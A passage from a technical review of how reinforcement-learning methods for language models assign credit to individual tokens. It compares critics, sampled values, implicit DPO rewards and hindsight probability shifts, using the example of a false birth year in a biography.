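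*DEEPO* (2026) compares training weights with annotated errors. In failed answers to questions about images and videos, hallucinated tokens received 1.75 to 1.80 times as much weight as other tokens. These weights came from entropy and the sign of the response's advantage, not from a critic. The difference in their effect on the model's outputs was smaller, at 1.15 to 1.25 times, because tokens the model is confident about have small gradients.

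Robotics researchers already have a suitable test. *RoboValue* (2026) finds the largest fall in a model's predicted value during a robot's task, takes the peak just before that fall as the estimated start of the failure, and measures how far the estimate is from the start annotators marked. Researchers could do the same with RAGTruth by training a critic on one score per response and checking whether its predicted value falls most at the first unsupported token.

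They would also need sampled values, because a critic that disagrees with the annotators might still be predicting reward correctly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by AI agents. The steps that the best AI judges identified as mistakes, together with the steps immediately around them, accounted for only 16% of the total fall in value, compared with 4% for randomly chosen steps. A critic that predicted reward perfectly would therefore often have disagreed with the judges about where a run went wrong.

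### From mathematics to recalled facts

The two causes of flattening that Li, Yan and colleagues identify do not depend on the subject matter. When a biography receives a single score, every prefix also has the same target, and neighbouring prefixes overlap as much as those in a mathematical solution. The effect may be weaker in a biography of 200 tokens than in the mathematics experiments, where responses could run to 8,192 tokens.

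Later contradictions are less likely to reveal factual errors than mathematical errors. A mistake in mathematics often leads to an impossible result, so a critic that misses the mistake at first may still detect it later. A biography that wrongly says "1947" may contain nothing that conflicts with that year. If the critic's value estimate does not fall when the year appears, it may never fall.

Whether a trained critic can detect the false year depends largely on which facts it has learned. Developers commonly start the critic from the same network as the policy, as Chen, Dong and colleagues did, so the two begin with much the same knowledge. If neither has learned when Moreau was born, the critic has no basis for giving "1947" a lower value than "1943". It might predict about 0.05 after either year, and so miss the small remaining fall at "1947". It could still learn that exact dates for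 obscure people are usually wrong, and lower its value at "in", as an exact critic would.

The critic could also learn the fact from the scores. If several biographies of Moreau that include "1947" all fail, their scores are some evidence against that year. But this would only help with people who appear repeatedly in training, and the critics that Chen, Dong and colleagues tested improved only modestly on responses they had already seen.

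The poor calibration on SimpleQA doesn't show what a critic trained on facts could do. After training on many wrong answers to obscure questions, such a critic would probably predict lower values for all answers to such questions. This would improve its calibration without helping it identify the false token. It is most likely to identify that token when the policy makes an occasional mistake about something it usually gets right. In those cases, the critic is likely to have learned the right answer too, and the exact value falls furthest at the false token.

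## Repairs to critics and the instability of value-based training

Researchers have tried several ways to make critics track changes in value within a response, and nearly all of them raise scores on mathematics benchmarks. Evaluating each repair means checking both whether the trained model improves and whether the critic's value estimates drop where the mistakes occur.

### Sampling instead of a critic

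The most direct repair is to drop the critic and estimate values by sampling during training, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) do in *VinePPO*. A robot can't easily go back to an earlier point in its task, but a language model can continue from any prefix. At chosen points in each response, the current policy writes $K$ continuations with scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, which give

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

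VinePPO leaves the rest of PPO unchanged and does not train the policy on the extra continuations. The estimated advantage is right on average even with $K=1$, and a larger $K$ makes it less noisy. To save computation, VinePPO estimates values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix at the end of a step and every token in the step gets the same advantage.

In Ada Moreau's biography, a step might be a sentence. "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in 1947" would then get a single weight, which would penalize "Lyon" as much as "1947". But that weight would also include the whole drop in value, wherever in the sentence it happened. With exact values, the sentence gets −0.62 for the model that guesses the year and −0.96 for the one that usually knows it. Sentence-level credit identifies the sentence with the error in both cases, although it can't identify the word.

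Sampling noise makes this less reliable. With nine continuations per point, the default in VinePPO, the −0.62 has a standard error of 0.16. A true sentence that leaves the value at 0.62 gets a weight of 0 on average, with a standard error of 0.23.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested the PPO critic that their method, VinePPO, replaces. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition mathematics and estimated the value after each reasoning step from 256 continuations. Measured against these estimates, the critic's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for GRPO's group average and 0.03 for VinePPO's estimates, so the critic had learned something about individual prefixes. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

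Explained variance, a standard check on a critic, would not have revealed this weakness. It measures the share of the variation in final scores that the critic's predictions account for, and here it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can do well on this measure by learning which problems and responses tend to succeed, without learning which step changed the outcome.

The sampled values also produced better policies. On the MATH benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. A smaller model, RhoMath 1.1B, scored 23.0%, 18.1% and 17.8% with the same three methods. When VinePPO sampled only one continuation per point, the smaller model still scored 19.9%. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated advantages, so the gap between them is good evidence that more accurate credit for reasoning steps improves training.

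Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, and it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and a third for the smaller. Longer responses require more computation. *Bringing Value Models Back* estimates that VinePPO would need 4.3 times as much computation per iteration as PPO for responses of 2,048 tokens, with four continuations from about every 120th token.

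Scoring continuations also takes more work in factual writing than in mathematics, where it only requires comparing the final answer with the known one. Every continuation of a biography needs a full fact check, so a ten-sentence biography with nine continuations per sentence would require checking 90 extra biographies. A checker able to do that could mark the false claim in the original with far less work.

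### Training the critic in three places

The remaining repairs mostly keep a critic and try to train it better. Li, Yan and colleagues traced flat predictions partly to using the same target at every token, so their method, SP3O, applies the critic's loss at only three tokens, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's training objective is unchanged.

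To measure the effect, they subtracted each response's average from both the predicted and the sampled values, leaving only the changes within the response. The mean squared error between the two then fell by 36% at the 30% mark, 11% at the 60% mark and 21% at the 90% mark. The critic tracks value better at these points, but it was also trained at them, so the figures do not measure its accuracy between them.

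In a 200-token biography, the critic would train at tokens 60, 120 and 180. If "1947" is the tenth token, the critic could learn from those later positions that biographies containing "1947" fail. It would get no direct training on what to predict just before or just after the year.

SP3O raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Further tests on the smaller model leave the reason for the gains unclear. With three positions chosen at random, the score was 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, even though random positions in a long response are usually far apart and should also have reduced both suspected causes of flattening.

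Removing the extra position near the end lowered the score from 45.6% to 44.1% and increased the rate of repetitive text from 1.1% to 18.3%. Some of SP3O's benefit may therefore come from discouraging repetition, which has little to do with locating mistakes.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic, using their result that each token adds a separate amount to the log-odds of success. An ordinary critic predicts the value of every prefix afresh. The TPPO critic gives one number, $f_\phi(s_i)$, at each position and adds these numbers up:

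$$\hat V_t=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first number sets the initial log-odds, and each later number is a change in the log-odds. The critic still trains only on final scores, with a loss of $-\log\hat V_t$ at every token of a successful response and $-\log(1-\hat V_t)$ at every token of a failed one.

Average benchmark scores rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The critic improved much less at predicting whether values would rise or fall. With the policy held fixed, its predictions moved in the same direction as the sampled values 52.7% of the time (95% CI 51.7% to 53.8%), compared with 50.7% (49.3% to 52.1%) for an ordinary critic with the same loss. The two intervals overlap slightly.

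Another of their results seems to show a larger improvement, but a critic that always predicted 0.5 would have done as well as TPPO's. They compared the sign of each estimated advantage with the sign obtained from sampled values, and TPPO agreed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO at four of the five checkpoints. These advantages used $\lambda=1$, where the weight is $R-\hat V_t$, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes the weight positive after a success and negative after a failure.

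Such a critic disagrees with the sampled values only where all the continuations had the same outcome as the original response, which makes the reference advantage exactly 0. These cases seem to have been more common in the PPO run, because its sampled values stayed constant over more of each response:

| Checkpoint | TPPO's gain in matching signs (points) | TPPO's lead in the share of intervals where the sampled value changed (points) |
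|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 19.0 |

The close match suggests that the gain mainly reflects differences between the two policies' responses, and not better credit assignment.

The way the critic learns also limits how sharply it can separate neighbouring tokens. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient of the loss with respect to the number at position $i$ is

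$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}(\hat V_t-R)$$

Suppose a 200-token biography scores 0 and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout. The gradient is 0.4775 for "1947" at the tenth token and 0.4750 for the next token. A single failed biography therefore gives almost no information about which of the two tokens caused the failure, and the critic has to learn this from differences across many responses.

Wang and colleagues report that the changes in log-odds had a standard deviation of 0.0021. A change that size moves a value of 0.5 by about 0.0005. Even if one token in a thousand accounted for all the variation, it would change the log-odds by only about 0.07 and the value by less than 0.02. By contrast, the false claim in their example lowered the sampled value by nearly 1. If these statistics are typical of the trained critic, its predictions change gradually over long stretches of text and cannot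 fall sharply at a false word.

### A critic that reasons first

The critic in *Bringing Value Models Back*, called GenAC, is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Dividing the rating by ten gives the value $\hat V$. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average score, because the chance of success depends on which model will finish the solution. The critic first learns from examples of reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat V)^2$.

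The design is meant to overcome the limits of estimating a value in one step. Ordinary critics had similar errors at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their accuracy varied widely between training runs that differed only in the random seed. Critics that reasoned before estimating a value were more accurate, varied less between runs and improved with size.

They were also better at choosing between possible next passages from the same prefix. The table shows how often each critic gave the highest value to the best passage.

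| Passages to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

This is the strongest evidence that a repaired critic localizes errors better. All the passages follow the same text, so a critic can't do well by recognizing easy problems. In one example, GenAC's value estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and its written analysis identified the mistake.

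The gain in benchmark scores was small by comparison. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. Three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.9%, with the best reaching 51.2%, and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. GenAC also needed about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO.

GenAC could not separate "Lyon" from "1947" either, because it assigns one value to each segment, and segments average 120 tokens, so a short biography would have only two or three. Its written analysis might identify the year as wrong, but training uses only the number at the end of that analysis. Reasoning also probably helps less with facts than with math, because a critic can redo a calculation but usually can't work out a birth year it never learned.

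The critic also has to learn what the policy is likely to do. GPT-5, given the same information about the policy but not trained as a critic, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained GenAC critic. Moreau's birth year would be enough for a critic to lower the value after "1947", but the size of the drop also depends on how likely the policy was to get the year right.

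### Categories, numbers and similar prefixes

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's single output with probabilities for 101 possible values, then averages the values, weighted by probability, to get the prediction. Training spreads each target over neighbouring values. On five sets of competition problems, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 15.9% to 18.7%. The average share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%.

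The paper also reports improvements on factual questions that a model answered with a search engine. Those scores depend on the final answers, so they don't show whether the critic identified where an answer went wrong. The new critic's predictions did match actual success rates more closely.

Chen, Dong and colleagues estimate values without a critic or extra sampling, by comparing the responses in a group. Their Numca method treats numbers as milestones and gives a prefix the average score of all responses that have produced the same numbers so far. On mathematics problems, its average error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group's average score. On science questions, where numbers are less common, the error was 0.217 for Numca and 0.215 for the group's average score.

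Numca suits the birth-year example unusually well. In the earlier group of eight biographies, four of the five that said "1943" were correct, and all three that said "1947" failed. The value would rise from 0.5 at the start to 0.8 after the true year, or fall to 0 after the false one. Numca would still share this credit among all the words since the previous number, and it could not isolate an invented prize that contained no number.

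Their more general method, Hista, averages the scores of other responses, giving more weight to those with similar internal representations in the policy. The method was more accurate than the group average in every subject they tested. It could have trouble detecting a wrong year, though, because prefixes that end in "1943" and "1947" may have very similar representations.

### Why training with a critic collapses

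A poor critic can make training collapse, as well as miss the mistake. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with standard PPO. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME ended at 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The paper traces the collapse to two faults in the critic's training.

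Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which is a bad starting point. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, so when it serves as a critic, its predictions rise through the response regardless of its content.

Suppose the critic's predicted values rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over a 200-token biography that scores 0. Each token raises the predicted value by 0.002, and at $\lambda=0.95$ these gains add up to a weight of about +0.04 for any token far from the end. A false year near the start would therefore get a small positive weight, while the last token would get −0.6. Training on such weights favours early tokens over late ones, which explains why the responses got shorter.

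The remedy is to pretrain the critic. Before the policy starts to learn, the developer freezes it, has it write responses and trains the critic on their scores. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic starts to overfit after 100 steps of pretraining. They also believe that late in pretraining the critic learns which tokens are advantageous, but they did not compare its predictions with sampled values.

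The second fault is that the final reward fades from the critic's own training target. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the target far from the end of a response consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, so the critic mostly learns from itself. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues use $\lambda=1$ for the critic's target and a separate, lower $\lambda$ for the policy's weights. With the critic's setting fixed at 1, they compared four settings for the policy:

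| λ for the policy | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

These results suggest that the critic had learned something useful about how value changes within a response, because a lower $\lambda$ makes the policy's weights depend more on those changes. The information could still be quite coarse, because at $\lambda=0.99$ the penalty for a fall in value halves only about every 69 tokens going back. In contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* and *Start Classifying* both found that $\lambda=1$ worked best for the policy, and *Start Classifying* also used a pretrained critic.

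Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and made $\lambda$ depend on the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

VAPO sets the policy's λ in generalized advantage estimation to 1 − 20/l, where l is the response length in tokens. λ is therefore 0.9 for a 200-token biography and 0.998 for a 10,000-token solution, so a fall in the critic's value estimate mainly affects about the preceding twentieth of the response. With several other changes, VAPO reached 60% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO. Accuracy was 11% without pretraining the critic, 33% without separate λ settings for the critic and the policy, and 45% without the length adjustment.

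Critic training was clearly essential to VAPO, but it does not account for the whole lead over DAPO. Restoring PPO's original clipping limits, which don't involve the critic, also lowered accuracy to 46%. When Wang and colleagues used VAPO as a baseline, it scored 32.0% on the smaller model and 37.6% on the larger one, compared with 34.6% and 37.5% for PPO. They used much smaller models and had a rival method to promote, so this is only weak evidence against VAPO.

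Training is also unstable because the critic and the policy keep changing together. Suppose the policy improves from getting Moreau's birth year right 5% of the time to 90%, so the exact value after "in" rises from 0.05 to 0.90. If the critic still predicts 0.05 there but correctly predicts 0 after the false year "1947" and 1 after the true year, the one-step penalty for the false year is 0.05 when it should be 0.90, and the true year gets +0.95 when it should get +0.10. In *VAPO*, the basic PPO setup gives the critic twice the policy's learning rate so that it can keep up, and both Wang and colleagues and Li, Yan and colleagues use four times the policy's rate.

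Errors in the critic also make the advantages noisier. *Start Classifying* found that an ordinary critic was overconfident about prefixes that were likely to fail. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.4. At $\lambda=1$, failures get an advantage of −0.4 instead of −0.1, and the rare successes get +0.6 instead of +0.9. This doubles the average squared advantage from 0.09 to 0.18, so training needs more samples to estimate the same gradient. Biographies of obscure people would often contain prefixes that are likely to fail.

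### One value for the whole response

*SPPO* (2026) instead does not estimate values within a response. It treats the entire response as one action, and its critic predicts the policy's probability of success from the prompt alone. Every token then gets the same weight, $R-V(\text{prompt})$. This resembles GRPO, but SPPO compares the reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so it needs only one response per prompt.

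The argument for this approach is that a single final score gives the critic very little information about individual tokens, so having it predict a value at every token mostly adds noise. Tests by Wang and colleagues give this some support. With eight responses per prompt, SPPO scored 35.6% and 38.0% on their two main models, against 34.6% and 37.5% for ordinary PPO. With one response per prompt, the larger model scored 37.3% and 37.4%. Removing the critic's predictions within the response therefore did almost no harm, as one would expect if those predictions carried little useful information.

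Such information may still be useful, since VinePPO's sampled values improved training. The argument is also less convincing for short factual answers than for long reasoning, where the value of a partial solution is hard to predict because a model may correct a mistake thousands of tokens later.

### Benchmark gains and localization

SP3O, GenAC, the categorical critics and the main TPPO experiments all trained the policy at $\lambda=1$, so better predictions mainly made the updates less noisy. Those predictions could therefore raise benchmark scores without concentrating the penalty on the token that caused the failure.

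Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the rest of the training setup. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary PPO, as did Li, Yan and colleagues. Both groups tested it on the same seven mathematics benchmarks but used different training problems. The model scored 37.5% in the first study and 48.5% in the second. That 11-point difference is larger than the gain from either repair, and ordinary PPO in the second study scored higher than TPPO in the first.

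Across the repairs, higher scores did not correspond to better localization. TPPO gained 8.4 points on the larger model although its critic was only slightly better at predicting the direction of change. GenAC was much better at ranking passages but gained only about one point over an ordinary pretrained critic.

A direct test of whether a critic can localize a factual error would hold the policy fixed and compare prefixes that differ in only one token. Researchers would take the critic's values for "Ada Moreau was born in Lyon in 1943" and for the same sentence with "1947", then compare the difference with the one estimated by sampling continuations from each prefix. A flat critic would assign both prefixes the same value. Recognizing easy prompts would not help the critic, because the text before the year is identical. The test would also need the critic's value just before the year, to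 check that the value falls at that token rather than many tokens later.

A test of the critic should include people whose birth years the policy usually gets right and people whose birth years it can only guess. When the policy gives a false year, a critic that tracks value would assign most of the blame to the year itself in the first group and to the decision to give a year in the second. A critic that had only learned to recognize false dates would mark the year in both groups.

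## Credit from the model's own probabilities and activations

Some researchers estimate token credit from the language model's own token probabilities or activations instead of using a critic.

### A reward for each token from preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has preferred one to the other. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

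$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. Each log-ratio acts as a reward for a whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

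$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

This implicit reward is positive for tokens that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why one can read the model's probabilities as action values, meaning the expected reward after choosing a particular token. They start from the ideal policy for a reward with a drift penalty, which satisfies

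$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}$$

Here $Q^*$ is what the ideal policy can expect after choosing $a_t$, counting both the reward and the penalty, and $V^*$ is the corresponding value of the prefix. Apart from a constant at each prefix, the model's logits are therefore action values. If the reward arrives only at the end, and the value of a finished response is its score, it follows that

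$$r_t=V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

This looks like a critic's one-step difference, but $V^*$ is not the plain average reward that a critic predicts. For a response-level reward, it works out to

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

where the average is over the reference model's continuations. The exponential gives successful continuations extra weight. With a large $\beta$, $V^*$ approaches the ordinary value, and with a small $\beta$ it approaches the best score still possible.

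The difference matters for Ada Moreau's birth year. Suppose the reference model is either the one that guesses the year or the one that usually knows it. The ideal scores are:

| Score | Guesses: "in" | Guesses: "1947" | Knows: "in" | Knows: "1947" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value drop | −0.57 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.90 |
| Implicit reward, β = 1 | −0.64 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.93 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.70 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

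At $\beta=0.1$, the false year gets most of the blame even when the model was guessing, because a 5% chance of success keeps $V^*$ high until the wrong year eliminates that chance. Even if the reference model wrote 1947 in 98% of samples, the year would get −0.61, compared with −0.02 under ordinary values.

Ideal implicit rewards would therefore find errors that a perfect critic would barely penalize. But these scores come from a policy that has already learned to avoid the false year. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every token scores zero. The method can locate an error only after the model has learned something about it from the preference data.

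### Errors planted in a summary

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on a small model, Pythia 2.8B, which they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores stood out at both changes and stayed much the same elsewhere. Since the second error was still visible, the model had not simply given low scores to everything after the first.

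This was early evidence that preferences between whole responses can teach a model where an error is. But the demonstration was qualitative, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge, with one example in the main text and a few more in an appendix. The errors were also blatant, and the post contained the correct details, so the model did not need to recall a fact from memory, as it would need to for Moreau's birth year.

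Later results were less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows token scores for one pair of responses to a general request. DPO gave almost the same score to every token, although a few wrong tokens, including a mistaken "13", scored lower.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the marked mathematics solutions in ProcessBench. Using Qwen3-0.6B, they compared DPO with an implicit process reward model, which learns the same log-ratio from right-or-wrong labels instead of preferences. DPO had an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100, and the implicit process reward model had 25.4.

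They attribute the weak results to the training objective, which constrains only the sum of the token scores. In theory, the ideal policy fixes every token's probability, but real data cover very few of the possible responses. If a rejected biography differs from the preferred one in its birth year, its wording and its closing sentence, training can lower its total score by lowering the token scores in any of the three.

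When two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel in the DPO loss. If two biographies first differ at the year, the loss would not directly raise or lower the probability of the earlier word "Lyon". Such pairs could make DPO's credit much more precise, but writing them requires knowing where the error is.

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it differently. At every prefix, they average the token scores so far and train this average to be high in successful responses and low in failed ones. This raised the F1 score to 39.1. Reinforcement learning with the resulting scores reached an average accuracy of 16.3% on reasoning problems, compared with 14.0% with DPO's scores. This change effectively turns the implicit reward into a critic with the same target at every prefix of a response, so it may have the same flattening problem as ordinary critics.

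### Scores that depend on wording

Implicit rewards also depend heavily on the exact words of a response. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the text. In a controlled test, they trained both kinds to score four responses that expressed agreement above four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were accurate only about 2% of the time.

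An accuracy near zero means training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from other wordings that could appear in the same place, even those with the same meaning. Explicit models avoid this because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations. The implicit models also did worse on paraphrased and translated responses in tests with ordinary chat data, but they were as good or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code.

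These tests ranked whole responses rather than locating errors within them. Still, a score that changes with the wording is a poor guide to which claim is false. The ranking of tokens may also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit rewards earlier in training had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

Razin and colleagues also show that a model's probabilities can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when the model cannot write a correct answer. They trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit rewards identified the valid route in 99.3% of new comparisons, but the model could not produce any valid routes. Similarly, a model might learn to score the correct year, "1943", above "1947" while still rarely writing it.

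### Telling the model how its answer turned out

Another approach uses hindsight. After the model has written a response, the developer adds information to the prompt, such as whether the response was right, and recomputes the probability of each token already written. The shift at a token is

$$z_t=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\text{information})-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This takes only one extra pass over the text and no new responses.

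If the model used the information perfectly, the shift after "correct" minus the shift after "incorrect" would equal the change in the value's log-odds, by the identity that Wang and colleagues proved. The two shifts would also have opposite signs wherever they were not zero, because a token's ordinary probability is a weighted average of its probability in successes and its probability in failures. For example, the model that guesses Moreau's birth year writes "in" with probability 0.4. That probability should fall to 0.03 if the biography will be right and rise to 1 if it will be wrong.

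In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) tested whether real models behave this way. They had Qwen3 models write four answers to each of 100 mathematics problems. They then rescored every answer twice, once with a note that it was correct and brilliantly argued, and once with a note that it was incorrect and terribly argued.

Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly moved under either note, and 8% to 10% moved noticeably under both. Of those that moved under both, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. The shifts therefore mostly reflected the presence of a note, not its verdict. A model that correctly conditioned on the outcome could not produce this pattern.

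The shifts were largest at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", and very small at digits and mathematical symbols. With the positive note, the digit 1 had a near-zero shift about 152,000 times and a large one about 1,600 times. Hindsight could still detect errors, because most digits in a solution follow directly from the text before them, and a wrong digit could be among the few with large shifts. He and colleagues did not compare the shifts with marked mistakes.

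They did check that the extravagant wording was not to blame. The next comparison covers every token the model could have written, and counts those whose probability changed noticeably under the positive note:

| Information added | Same direction under the negative note | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that the answer is right or wrong | 89–92% | 5–6% |
| The true answer, marked as correct or incorrect | 72–76% | 11–14% |
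| A full correct or incorrect solution | 64–65% | 19–21% |

The more the two notes differed in content, the more often they moved probabilities in opposite directions. But even complete solutions mostly moved them in the same direction.

### Training on hindsight

Several methods from 2026 train on these shifts. They use self-distillation, in which the model with extra information acts as a teacher for the same model without it. He et al. compared five of these methods with GRPO and with their own method, CSCR, on competition mathematics. In all five, the extra information was the right answer. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

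| Method | Use of the extra information | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 47.7% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | None | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| OPSD | Copies the teacher's probabilities | 46.7% | 68.7% |
| SDPO | Turns feedback into token targets through the teacher | 47.8% | 69.5% |
| SRPO | Uses GRPO for right answers and SDPO for wrong ones | 48.7% | 70.1% |
| RLSD | Lets the reward set the direction and the shift set the size | 48.7% | 69.3% |
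| RLCSD | Contrasts right and wrong responses | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| CSCR | Reduces the weight of tokens that shift a lot | 53.7% | 73.3% |

RLCSD was the only one of the five to beat GRPO on average, and the margin was small. Its contrast should remove some of the shift that any added text would cause. That fits the theory, in which credit depends on the difference between the two shifts.

CSCR treats a large shift as a sign that a token is merely sensitive to added text, and reduces that token's weight by up to a fifth. CSCR's gains are substantial, but they only weakly support that interpretation, because raising the same tokens' weights by up to a fifth also improved on GRPO.

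He and colleagues also tested using the shift to decide whether to reward or penalize a token. They gave the model the right answer and, at tokens with large shifts, replaced the sign of GRPO's advantage with the sign of the shift. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, yet every run collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". The collapse is a good reason to treat ratios between policies as Zhang does, as only proxies for credit unless someone checks them against sampled continuations or direct interventions.

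### Telling the model what was wrong

Hindsight looks more useful when the added information is specific. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a user profile, such as a preference for mornings, and compared texts that differed only in the words related to it. The model's probabilities shifted most at those words, though the experiment tested preferences rather than facts.

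*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* applies this to database queries. Its method, MRTPO, finds the tokens relevant to a reward by scoring the response under two prompts. One contains all the information available to the automatic checkers, including the required format, any error message and a correct query. The other omits the information for that reward. Both prompts contain added text, so most of the generic effect that He and colleagues found should cancel.

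The method measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are at each token. If $q_t$ is that distance and $\bar q$ is its average over the response, the token's weight is

$$w_t=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the credit follows relevance. The weight multiplies the response's advantage for that reward, so the outcome still decides between praise and blame, and the shift only decides where most of it goes. In one example, a query read from a table called "telefone", which did not exist, when it should have used "phone". Most of the penalty for the failed query went to the wrong table name and the selected columns.

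Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered 73.2% of database questions correctly with this method, compared with 71.6% when the same rewards were spread evenly over each response. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 67.3% to 68.6%, but its results with evenly spread rewards varied between runs by more than this 1.3-point gain. The paper illustrates the localization with examples but does not measure it against marked errors.

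A similar method could work well for facts. If the developer adds "Ada Moreau was born in 1943" to the prompt, the model's probability of "1947" should fall sharply while that of "Lyon" hardly changes. This should work even if the model was confident of the wrong year, when ordinary values barely fall. But the developer must already know the right year, so the method only turns an outside correction into token weights. Telling the model only that the biography contains an error would be much less useful if the model can't identify the false claim.

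### Agreement between the model's own responses

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, look for errors by comparing a model's responses with one another. They start from the observation that a model often gets a fact wrong while reasoning even though it can state the fact correctly when asked about it separately. They had two Qwen3-4B models answer 2,500 questions. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the step with the hallucination and, if the error was factual, turned that step into a separate question. The smaller model answered the separate question correctly for nearly 70% of the hallucinations.

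The exact figure depends on the larger model's judgment, and some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But these errors are promising targets for training, because the model does not need to learn a new fact.

Their method, SSC-GRPO, samples a group of responses as GRPO does and splits each into steps. For each step, the model being trained judges whether each of the other responses supports it (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). A weighted sum of these judgments gives the step's consistency score, with more weight on responses that earned a good reward. If $z_k$ is this score for step $k$, standardized within the response, every token in the step gets its usual advantage $A$ multiplied by

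$$w_k=\text{clip}\left(1+\text{sign}(A)\,c\,z_k,\;1-\epsilon_c,\;1+\epsilon_c\right)$$

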